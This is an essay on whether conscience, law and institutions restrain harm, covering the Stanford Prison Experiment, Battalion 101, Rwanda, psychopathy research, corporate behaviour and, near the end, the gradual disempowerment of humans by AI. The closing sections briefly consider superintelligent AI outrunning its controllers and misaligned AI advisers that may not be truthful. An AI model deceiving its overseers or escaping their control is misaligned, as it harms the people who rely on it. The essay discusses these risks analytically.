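In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. He chose 24 healthy young men and divided them at random into guards and prisoners. He had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days, because some guards were humiliating the prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded that the role of guard was enough to make ordinary people cruel.

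Thibault Le Texier went through the recordings and papers for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had given the guards a daily schedule, rules and ideas for degrading the prisoners. Many of these came from a mock prison that a student, David Jaffe, had already run. When one guard held back, Jaffe, who served as warden, urged him to be tougher and told him that the results would help to reform real prisons. Another guard later said he had been acting a part to give the researchers what they wanted.

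Reicher and Haslam ran their own prison for the BBC in 2001, with 15 men, and gave the guards no such coaching. The guards were uneasy with their power and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Everybody then tried to live as a commune of equals, but the commune soon faltered. Some of the men began planning a harsher regime of their own, and the researchers stopped the study on the eighth day. The men knew they would be on television, which probably made the guards gentler.

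The part of Zimbardo's study that holds up is closer to Milgram's result. A uniform alone doesn't make people cruel, but some ordinary students, perhaps a third of the guards, will torment other students for days if the people in charge encourage it and give a respectable reason, and most of the others won't stop them.

### The men of Battalion 101

Unlike laboratory experiments, the case of Reserve Police Battalion 101 involved real killing. The battalion was a German unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, whom the army considered too old to be much use. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, in tears, told them to round up the Jewish inhabitants, keep the men fit for work, and shoot everyone else, including the children. He added that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did. By evening the others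 had shot some 1,500 people.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs that day from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it, counting those who asked for other duties after a few killings or hid until it was over. At least 80 per cent kept shooting. Those who refused suffered little worse than insults and unpleasant duties, and Browning knows of no case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

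Browning thinks most of the men killed because everyone else was doing it. A man who stepped out left the horrible work to his comrades and looked like a coward. Those who stepped out tended to say they were too weak, which let the others go on thinking of themselves as strong.

Daniel Goldhagen read the same files and argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they thought it right. He held that German culture had long contained a hatred of Jews and a desire to get rid of them. In his view, people who merely give in to pressure don't beat and mock their victims first, or pose for photographs with them.

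The two historians disagree about whether the men acted against their consciences. The testimony can't settle it, because a suspect in the 1960s had good legal reasons to deny hating Jews. Many of the men were sick with distress after the first massacre, and their officers handed out alcohol, which is hard to explain if the men approved of what they had done. Browning adds that the unit included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture and seem to have behaved much like the rest. But it is hard to imagine the same men shooting 1,500 people in a Hamburg suburb because a major asked them to. Pressure from comrades probably explains why they went along that morning, and years of propaganda probably explain why so few felt they owed the victims anything.

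### How many took part in Rwanda?

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Soldiers and militias led the killing, but many farmers from the Hutu majority joined in with machetes and clubs, often attacking their neighbours.

The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in attacks during the Rwandan genocide, which is 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Omar McDoom puts the share at roughly one in five. Rwanda's community courts later tried about a million people, but around two-thirds of the cases concerned looted or damaged property. So at least four in five Hutu men probably didn't attack anyone, even though the government, radio broadcasters and armed gangs were telling them to attack.

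That sounds better than Battalion 101, but the figures measure different things. In Józefów an officer gave every man an order, while in much of Rwanda the organisers needed only some of the men in each place. We don't know how many would have refused if a gang had come to every door. Very few people tried to stop the killing, and trying would have been extremely dangerous.

Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers who had confessed. Few spoke of a long-standing hatred of Tutsi, and many had got on well with Tutsi neighbours. They mostly mentioned fear of the Tutsi-led rebel army advancing on the capital and of what other Hutu would do to them if they stayed at home. Killers have reasons to describe themselves as frightened rather than hateful. But McDoom found that a man was also more likely to take part if other killers lived nearby or in his own household. Lee Ann Fujii's *Killing Neighbors*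 (2009) describes men who went out with the gangs and also helped particular Tutsi they knew.

### What the cases have in common

When an order comes from somebody who seems entitled to give it, people can feel that the decision isn't theirs. They can also expect the others to obey. Reciprocators do their part when they expect others to do theirs, whether in a massacre or in providing a public good. People are also more willing to take part when the work is divided, as in the version of Milgram's experiment where somebody else pressed the switch. A month after the massacre at Józefów, Battalion 101 left most of the shooting to auxiliaries from Soviet territory, and its own men found rounding people up much easier to live with than shooting them.

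Ideology and fear change which acts trouble a person's conscience. A man who believes his neighbours are about to murder his children may feel guilty for not attacking first. Leaders of genocides nearly always claim to be acting in self-defence, which suggests they expect their followers to need a moral reason.

Many writers add dehumanisation, or treating people as animals or things. Rwandan radio called Tutsi cockroaches, and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated that one station's broadcasts accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in the violence of the genocide. It is less clear how much of that effect came from the insults themselves. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that thinking of people as less than human made participants more willing to harm them for gain, but no more willing to harm them as punishment. People who want revenge want their victims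 to understand what is happening to them. Dehumanisation may therefore help explain people who attack others for loot better than people who attack because they think their victims deserve it.

People find it hard to stop when harm increases in small steps. Someone who has given a shock of 135 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 150, and if he does refuse, he has to wonder whether he was wrong to give the previous nine. Policemen who have already massacred one village face the same problem, and they usually find the second massacre easier.

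The trembling teachers, the drunken policemen and the gang members who hid a friend show that people in all these cases still had a conscience. But it rarely made them refuse an authority that seemed legitimate, especially when the victim was a stranger or belonged to a group they had learned to fear. The law protected the victims no better, since the German and Rwandan states gave the orders and their police and officials carried them out. These cases therefore give little support to the argument from selfish people, even though they might suggest that values which fail so easily can't be what keeps us safe. Fear of the law also can't have held back the few who refused in Józefów, because the state had ordered the killing.

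### Those who can't hit back

People can stop caring about others without being ordered to. Farmers and fishers stay on good terms partly because they need each other, but a victim who can offer nothing and threaten nothing depends on kindness alone. Farmed animals everywhere are in this position. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens raised for about six weeks in a crowded shed. Many breeding sows live for months in stalls too narrow to turn around in.

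Few people say that animals hardly matter, though anyone who thinks so won't see a failure of conscience here. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people, and another 62 per cent said that they deserve some protection from harm. Most of them also eat meat from farms they would rather not visit.

As in Milgram's laboratory, people find it easier to go along with harm when they are at a distance from it and someone else inflicts it. They also seem to adjust their beliefs about animals to suit what they eat. In a 2010 experiment, Brock Bastian and two co-authors of *Meta-Milgram*, Steve Loughnan and Nick Haslam, gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status.

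The law mostly follows the same pattern. The American statute that requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them excludes chickens, and many state cruelty laws exempt customary farming practices. Voters are sometimes kinder to animals than shoppers are. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs and pork from tightly caged animals, although many of them had been buying the cheap eggs. Voting takes almost no effort, and the result binds everyone, so nobody has to be the only one paying more for food.

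## What happens when people without a conscience hold power?

A few people, unlike the distressed participants in Milgram's experiments, seem to have hardly any conscience. They live under the same laws as everyone else, and some end up running companies or governments. If law, competition and reputation keep them in check, the moral baseline most people share may matter less than claimed in the reply to the argument from selfish people.

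### A score out of forty

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave psychopathy its modern description in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). The people he described were charming and seemed sane, but they lied without shame and felt no remorse. According to a summary of his list in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, they also failed to plan ahead or to learn from punishment. Cleckley didn't think they were all criminals.

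Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned this description into the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a total of 0 to 40. Researchers usually count 30 or more as psychopathy, though some use 25 to pick out milder cases. Some items cover how he treats people, such as lying and manipulation, or his emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse. Others cover an impulsive and irresponsible way of life. Five more cover poor self-control, behaviour problems in childhood, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of release from custody, and committing many types of crime.

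Those five items are worth ten points. Someone with no criminal record who behaved well as a child and keeps his temper can score at most 30, and only with full marks on everything else, including impulsiveness. So a patient swindler who feels nothing for his victims and has never been caught would usually score below the cut-off. The checklist is therefore not well suited to studying people who avoid getting caught.

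The cut-off score of 30 is also only a convention, since most of the evidence suggests that psychopathic people differ from others by degree.

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism as the "dark triad". Narcissists think they are superior and want others to admire them. Machiavellians take a cynical view of people and manipulate them for gain. All three traits involve some callousness, but Machiavellians tend to plan, while psychopathic people often act on impulse. Researchers mostly measure the triad with questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

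### Why the estimates differ so much

Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, assessed 638 people in British households with a shorter version of Hare's psychopathy checklist, scored out of 24. They estimated that 0.6 per cent of the population would score 13 or more, the lenient cut-off (the strict one is 18).

Other studies report much higher rates of psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people and found an average rate of 4.5 per cent, though the samples ranged from zero to 21 per cent. The average was 1.2 per cent in studies that used a version of Hare's checklist and 5.4 per cent in those that used other methods, mostly questionnaires.

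Part of the gap comes from how some questionnaires set their cut-offs. A common scale sets the average score at 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of people score 65 or more and about 2 per cent score 70 or more, whatever the test measures. A researcher who puts the cut-off at 65 will therefore classify about one ordinary person in fifteen as psychopathic. In two of the student samples, people counted as psychopathic if they agreed with at least half of 16 statements, including that success goes to the fittest and the losers don't matter.

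The average also varied by group, from 1.9 per cent for ordinary residents to 8.1 per cent for students and 12.9 per cent for people in certain organisations, though the last figure comes from only three samples totalling 668 people.

A questionnaire can also produce low figures if it counts only people with many extreme traits. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried six definitions on 682 Spaniards and concluded that about 0.55 per cent had psychopathy and 1.65 per cent a milder form. Psychology students recruited the participants from their relatives and friends, who may be nicer than average. Still, about 1 per cent seems a fair estimate under a strict definition, and anyone who quotes 5 or 10 per cent is probably using a looser one.

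### Knowing the rules without minding them

Psychopathic people could lack a conscience because they don't know what is wrong, or because they know and don't care. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. Some dilemmas involved saving several people by harming one person with one's own hands, and others involved less direct harm. All three groups made much the same judgments and found the hands-on harm harder to justify. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

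The study was small, and offenders have reason to give respectable answers. An earlier experiment by James Blair (1995) had suggested that psychopaths' moral understanding was also impaired. Most children can see that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission. Blair's psychopathic inmates treated both kinds of act as wrong even when they were allowed. He suspected the inmates were trying to show how much they had reformed.

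To keep inmates from trying to impress people by condemning everything, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told them that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong only because of a rule. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict who sorted the acts correctly. But *Psychopaths and blame* objects that knowing the number made the task easier, and that a clever person can do well by noticing how others use moral words. Intelligence explained about half of the variation in answers, and inmates who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

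*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ in their own standards and, to some extent, in their understanding of society's. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests that they also find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do.

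Most people without a conscience know the rules well enough to follow them if they have a reason to, which is the important point for law. They are like a babysitter who knows she shouldn't drug the baby and wonders only whether she is on camera.

### Playing for money

If psychopathic people were simply selfish, they would play economic games as the selfish model predicts. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two Greek prisons. In one game, two inmates each chose privately whether to cooperate. Each earned 7 if both cooperated and 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, he earned 1 and the other earned 9. A purely selfish player never cooperates, but 55 per cent of the 105 inmates did.

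The inmates who refused to cooperate in one game described themselves as more psychopathic than those who cooperated, averaging 62 versus 55 on a questionnaire scored from 26 to 104. The inmates who betrayed a partner's trust in another game also had higher scores.

A third game resembled the builder's chain of corrupt officials. An inmate playing a public official chose between two bids, one of which might come with a larger bribe for him and a worse project for the public. The 11 who took the larger bribe had much higher psychopathy scores than the 12 who didn't. But the 12 averaged 25.75, which is below the supposed minimum score of 26, so some answers were probably missing or scored differently. I would not rely on this result.

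The evidence from outside prison is less consistent. Balafoutas and colleagues review an experiment by James Rilling and colleagues with 30 volunteers. Men who scored higher for psychopathy on one questionnaire cooperated less, but a second questionnaire showed no such link.

Some psychopathic people don't pursue their own interests well. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes an experiment in which callous convicts with little anxiety gave away less in the dictator game, as expected. But they also rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which cost them money. In contrast, Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira (2010) found that more psychopathic Japanese students accepted more unfair offers. The convicts may have been angrier or more impulsive than the students, and anger can lead players to reject offers they would profit from accepting.

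### One boss in five?

In September 2016, City A.M. ran a story titled *One in five chief executives are psychopaths, study says*, and other outlets ran similar ones. The figure came from doctoral research by Nathan Brooks, working with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. A press release from the Australian Psychological Society said that 21 per cent of 261 professionals in supply-chain management had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. Most of the 261 were not chief executives.

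The people in purchasing had also filled in a questionnaire with a cut-off of 65, which about 7 per cent of an ordinary population would reach. A rate three times as high may reflect something about people in purchasing, but it doesn't show that a fifth of them, let alone a fifth of bosses, would score 30 on Hare's checklist.

A journal later retracted a review article by Brooks and Fritzon that had repeated the claim. Retraction Watch (2018) reports that Fritzon had paraphrased another student's dissertation, which she said she did by mistake. Nobody reported a fault in the data, so the retraction is not a good reason to reject the figure.

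*12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (Croom, 2021) gives a lower figure for senior managers, 12 per cent, and says this is up to 12 times the rate in the general population. That comparison assumes a general rate of 1 per cent, which is roughly what the checklist finds. If the 12 per cent comes from a questionnaire, as the earlier figure did, it isn't comparable with the 1 per cent.

The best evidence on managers comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, used Hare's psychopathy checklist to assess 203 managers and professionals whom the companies had chosen for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more. The Daily Mail reported this as *One in 25 bosses 'is a psychopath'*, and Mediaite, relying on that story, misreported the figure as 25 per cent.

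With only eight people, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 2 and 8 per cent, even if the 203 had been a random sample. They weren't, because their employers had picked them out as promising. Babiak did all the scoring himself, leaving out two items about crime that didn't apply and scaling up the rest. After converting the scores to the shorter checklist, he and his colleagues found that 3 per cent of the managers passed the strict cut-off, compared with 0.2 per cent of a sample of ordinary Americans. But the average manager scored slightly lower than the average person in that sample, and four-fifths of the managers scored between 0 and 3 out of 40.

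Colleagues thought the managers with high scores communicated well and had good ideas, but managed people badly and worked poorly in a team. Their superiors also rated their performance lower. Yet several were already directors or vice-presidents, and the companies were as likely to mark them out for higher posts as they were other managers.

### Chief executives and politicians

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples in *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2018). People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective when they did. Both links were weak, so psychopathy neither ensures that someone reaches the top nor does much to stop them. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Landay warns that threatening leaders stress their staff and drive them to leave. Emily Grijalva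 and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern for narcissism, which helps people become leaders but doesn't on average make them better at it.

Few chief executives will take a personality test, so researchers look for indirect signs. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick (2007) rated the narcissism of 111 chief executives in the computer industry, partly by the size of their photographs in annual reports. The more narcissistic ones made bolder acquisitions, and their firms had bigger gains and bigger losses but did no better or worse overall. Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner (2018) rated 101 hedge fund managers from videos and found that those who seemed more psychopathic earned lower returns. Competition evidently reduced their returns a little but hadn't put them out of business.

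In a similar study of 151 American senators, ten Brinke and other colleagues (2016) looked at how many fellow senators supported each senator's bills. Senators need votes from colleagues, who can refuse to give them. Senators who behaved in a more psychopathic way didn't gain influence when they took on leadership roles, while more virtuous ones did.

Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) asked biographers and other experts to rate the personalities of 42 American presidents. Presidents rated as bolder, a trait some psychologists count as part of psychopathy, tended to rank higher in historians' ratings of performance. Those rated as more impulsive and antisocial were more likely to face impeachment attempts and to tolerate misconduct by subordinates. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) used expert ratings to compare autocrats with other politicians around the world, and found that autocrats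 scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Some of this result is circular, because experts who know that a man has jailed his opponents will probably rate him as callous for that reason. The result is still worrying, because an autocrat can dismiss the judges who might restrain him.

### A test of law without conscience

In a large sample of male prisoners in North America, 15.7 per cent scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist, the cut-off for psychopathy. If one man in a hundred is in prison, and 16 per cent of prisoners and 1 per cent of other men reach that cut-off, then out of 10,000 men, 16 psychopathic men would be in prison and 99 would be free. A psychopathic man would be about sixteen times as likely as another man to be in prison, but on any given day about six out of seven psychopathic men would be free.

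Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman (2011) give a much higher figure, estimating that 93 per cent of psychopathic American men were in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. They assumed that psychopathy is as common among men on probation as among prisoners, which seems unlikely, since courts tend to give probation for lesser offences.

Psychopathic men in prison are there because the threat of prison didn't deter them. Locking them up protects other people for a while, but only after somebody has suffered. According to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, psychopathic offenders commit twice as many violent crimes as other offenders and are at least five times as likely to commit another. The psychopathy checklist exaggerates the connection between psychopathy and prison, though, because a criminal record raises the score.

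Their failure to respond to threats may also have little to do with conscience. Kant assumed his devils could reason, but someone who doesn't plan ahead or learn from punishment will do Becker's calculation badly, so he may commit crimes that a patient person with equally little conscience would avoid.

Patient people without a conscience would make a better test, and Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2017) came close to running it. In experiments with 1,750 people, those who scored high on any of the three dark traits cheated more when there was little risk of getting caught. When punishment became a serious risk, only psychopathy still predicted cheating. Machiavellians held back unless the experimenters had first worn down their self-control, an effect that other laboratories have often failed to reproduce. The sums were small, but the results fit the idea that penalties can restrain callous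 people who think ahead, as long as they are likely to be caught.

Stephanie Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues (2010) asked psychologists and lawyers to describe a successful psychopath they had known. By their accounts, these people were as callous and dishonest as the textbook psychopath, but more disciplined and organised.

If a callous executive grows rich by selling good products, and obeys the law only because he might get caught, the checks on him are working. His success counts against them only if he got it by doing harm that nobody punished. We know little about how often this happens, partly because researchers mostly meet the criminals who got caught. Popular accounts often present Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud for many years, as a model corporate psychopath, but The Psychologist finds very little direct evidence linking psychopathy with white-collar crime.

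All of this evidence comes from societies where nearly everyone else has a conscience. When a callous manager falsifies the accounts, an honest bookkeeper may report him, and the judge will probably be honest too. If 4 per cent of officials would take a bribe, 82 per cent of cases would still survive the chain of five. But the majority also helps callous people, because swindlers need people who trust them and tyrants need people who obey orders. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether callous people would be more or less dangerous as the majority, as in Byrnes's step from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. They would find fewer people to cheat, but hardly anyone would have a reason to arrest them except personal gain.

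## Do firms keep the limits of the people inside them?

A firm, like a callous executive, needs other people to carry out its plans. It has no empathy or conscience of its own, and it usually exists mainly to make money for its owners. Yet most people eat food from such firms every day without expecting to be poisoned. So firms seem to support the argument from selfish people to AI.

### Companies as superintelligences

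Some writers say that large companies already are misaligned superintelligences. *The UFAI among us*, a forum essay, describes companies as AI systems with people for parts ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"). For example, Joe, who works for Apple, wants money for himself but spends his day making money for Apple, so the company's goal isn't simply the sum of its employees' goals. One commenter replied that the goal still comes from people, namely the shareholders. The essay's author admitted using the term more for emotional impact than accuracy.

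Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points to differences in ability when he answers people who hope to control AI the way governments control companies. A company can design a rocket that no single engineer could design, but it can't act on an idea that nobody in it would recognize as good. Companies are also slow, which he thinks is a big part of why governments can control them. A superintelligent program could be faster and smarter than anyone trying to restrain it.

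Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes similar points about ability, but it also points out that companies are run by humans, which would matter even if AI systems were no cleverer than companies. Tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but even their employees might balk at turning everybody into paperclips. Managers also have their own interests. If they had a rival company's chief executive murdered, they would risk prison while the profits went to the shareholders.

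Employees can refuse an order, resign, tell a journalist or quietly do something milder than they were told to do. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, though other companies took over the work.

If this reply is right, the moral baseline restrains firms too. But people may follow their conscience much less at work than at home.

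### A mouse for ten euros

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered people in Germany money to let a healthy mouse die. The mice were left over from laboratories, which would otherwise have killed them, and the experimenters paid for the survivors to live out their lives. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less.

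Other participants traded as buyers and sellers. Each seller had charge of a mouse, and if he and a buyer agreed on how to divide €20, both got paid and the mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade at that price. In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent were. A seller in the larger market could tell himself that refusing might not save a mouse, because his buyer could turn to one of the two spare sellers. Similarly, quitting an objectionable job may not prevent the harm if somebody else will take it.

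Markets may not have caused the difference, though, because people who decided alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) let people decide repeatedly without a market, the gap largely disappeared. This is still a reason to worry about firms, because employees make the same sort of decision week after week.

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran them all online with 18,123 people in total. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. If we pick at random one person who competed and one who didn't, the competitor will have behaved worse about 52 times in 100.

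The results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten such designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

So competition doesn't seem to corrupt individuals much, at least over an hour and for small sums. But it also affects which firms survive, and these experiments couldn't test that. Suppose one of ten builders leaves the insulation out of his walls and charges £1,000 less. Customers can't see inside the walls, so he gets the work, and the other nine must copy him or close. Andrei Shleifer (2004) argued that competition spreads practices such as child labour and bribery in this way, even if the owners are no greedier than anyone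 else.

### Bankers tossing coins

A firm's culture could also weaken its employees' honesty. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on every toss. Beforehand, half answered questions about their job, such as which bank employed them, and the rest answered questions about things like television.

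The employees who had been thinking about television reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about the bank reported 58.2 per cent, which suggests that about a quarter of them cheated. Similar questions made no significant difference to 133 people from other industries or to 222 students. The bankers seemed to be ordinary, fairly honest people who applied a lower standard when they thought of themselves as bankers.

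The result hasn't been replicated well elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, gave the same task to 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in Asia and the Pacific, along with people from other jobs. They found some dishonesty, but thinking about work didn't significantly increase it among the bankers.

But the banks that took part may have been unusually honest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. A bank that expected embarrassing results had good reason to decline. Cohn and his co-authors made this point in reply, and noted that the bank they had studied was involved in trading and investment. The evidence therefore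 doesn't show that banking in general makes people dishonest, though some banks may.

### Nobody did the whole thing

Dividing a task is a more reliable way to get decent people to do harm. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) had dictators choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About a quarter of those who decided alone chose the selfish option. When two dictators shared one recipient, and the selfish option took effect only if both chose it, about two-thirds chose it. Either dictator could have guaranteed the stranger a fair share, but each could also tell himself that the other was free to do so. Each group had only about twenty dictators.

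In a later experiment, Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber (2020) put people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. All eight mice died if even one member took the money. More people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse, mostly because they expected somebody else to take it anyway.

Hiring someone to make the choice has a similar effect. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) let some dictators choose an agent to divide the money for them. Agents competed for the job, and the dictators increasingly chose agents who gave recipients little. Recipients ended up with much less than when dictators divided the money themselves. The dictators could say they hadn't taken anything from anyone, and the agents could say they were only doing what their clients wanted.

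Delegating also shifts the blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) let the victims of an unfair division pay to punish people. When somebody had delegated the decision, victims mostly punished the delegate who made the unfair choice and largely spared the person who passed it on. A manager who dislikes being blamed can therefore set a target that nobody can meet honestly and leave the method to his staff.

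A building firm can leave out insulation even when each person involved does something ordinary. The director demands lower costs, the site manager draws up a schedule with no time for insulating, the plasterer covers the uninsulated wall, and a salesman who has never seen the wall promises the buyer a warm house. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Many people worked on those engines over several years, and the people harmed were strangers who breathed slightly dirtier air.

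A duty to make profits for the owners removes responsibility in another way. Suppose a company can gain £1 million by dumping waste in a river, where it does £3 million of damage. A shareholder with a ten-thousandth of the shares would gain £100, and she might well refuse it if she saw the river. But nobody asks her, and the manager assumes she wants the money and feels that paying for proper disposal would be giving away what is hers. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) argue that companies should ask shareholders what they want, because many of them care about more than the share price.

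The legal duty to pursue profit is looser than managers sometimes suggest. American courts rarely overrule a board that gives up some profit for a decent reason, and British law requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment. Even Milton Friedman (1970), who argued that executives should make as much money as they can for the owners, added that they should follow the law and ethical custom. He relied on shared values to limit how selfish firms could be.

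These experiments weaken the argument that firms are safe because the people in them can refuse. Firms are good at arranging work so that refusing doesn't occur to anyone. But some restraint remained in every experiment. About a third of the paired dictators still chose the fair option, and about a quarter of the mouse sellers wouldn't sell. People probably also refuse more often when the harm is plain, certain and terrible. A site manager who would skip the insulation would probably be horrified by an order to wall up a tenant.

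### Breathing the same air

Shared human needs limit what even a ruthless owner will want, just as they limit what a callous cook will want. The owner also needs his staff and customers to stay alive.

Owners' need for clean air limits their firms only loosely. Suppose a selfish owner holds a tenth of a firm that can gain £10 million by polluting a city of a million people, himself included, at a cost of £50 each. The city loses £50 million, while he gains £1 million and loses £50. Sharing the city's air would stop him only if the pollution were bad enough to threaten his life or drive away the workers he relied on.

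This limit also fails to prevent slow damage. Companies sold leaded petrol for about a century, even though their executives' own children breathed the fumes. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so only in 2021. A tobacco company needs living smokers, but it may lose little money by killing them slowly. If it discounts future income by 8 per cent a year, a sale thirty years from now is worth about a tenth of a sale today.

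The needs that owners share with everyone else restrain firms best when the harm would be a sudden catastrophe. For example, no owner would profit from burning off the atmosphere, so we don't need a law to stop one from trying.

### When nobody needs the workers

Firms and governments also depend on people's cooperation. A factory owner with no sympathy for his workers must still pay them enough to come in, and he loses money when they strike. Rulers need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

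Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people. People also steer institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy. If AI systems take over most work and decisions, institutions will need people less, and people's votes and purchases will have less influence. Losing influence in one area then speeds up its loss in others, since whoever has economic power can influence politics and culture. Humans could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

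Suppose a selfish government collects £80 billion a year in taxes on people's work. Schools and clinics cost it £15 billion, and without them those taxes would fall by 30 per cent, or £24 billion. It pays for them because it comes out £9 billion ahead. If AI did most of the work and those taxes brought in only £20 billion, closing the schools and clinics would lose the government £6 billion in taxes and save it £15 billion. It could probably afford them more easily than before, because it could tax the AI firms, but it would no longer have a selfish reason to pay for them.

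*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that rely on oil money and don't need their citizens' labour. It proposes taxing AI soon, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. The tax would raise money, but it wouldn't make governments depend on their citizens again. The comparison with oil is also disputed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Dependence on workers may matter most where institutions and norms are weak.

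### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that losing wages isn't the same as losing income. If AI does all the work, the profits go to the people who own the capital. They can let AI systems invest for them and still decide what to buy, and governments can tax the AI systems' earnings. The essay also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them. They would have strong reason to make a deal with each other before that happened. The essay guesses that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

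That is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is much less comforting for people who own nothing but their ability to work. It also assumes that the AI advisers are truthful, and misaligned ones may not be.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control. It points out that, with or without AI, one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite against one person. AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to conspire with each other, so it expects checks and balances to last.

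Competition can harm the powerless even when no one conspires against them. Chicken farmers, for example, keep their sheds crowded because they compete with each other. A lone human is safer than a chicken partly because most other people would object to anyone treating him that way, and because some of them could be treated that way next. AI systems that lacked basic human values might have neither reason to protect him.

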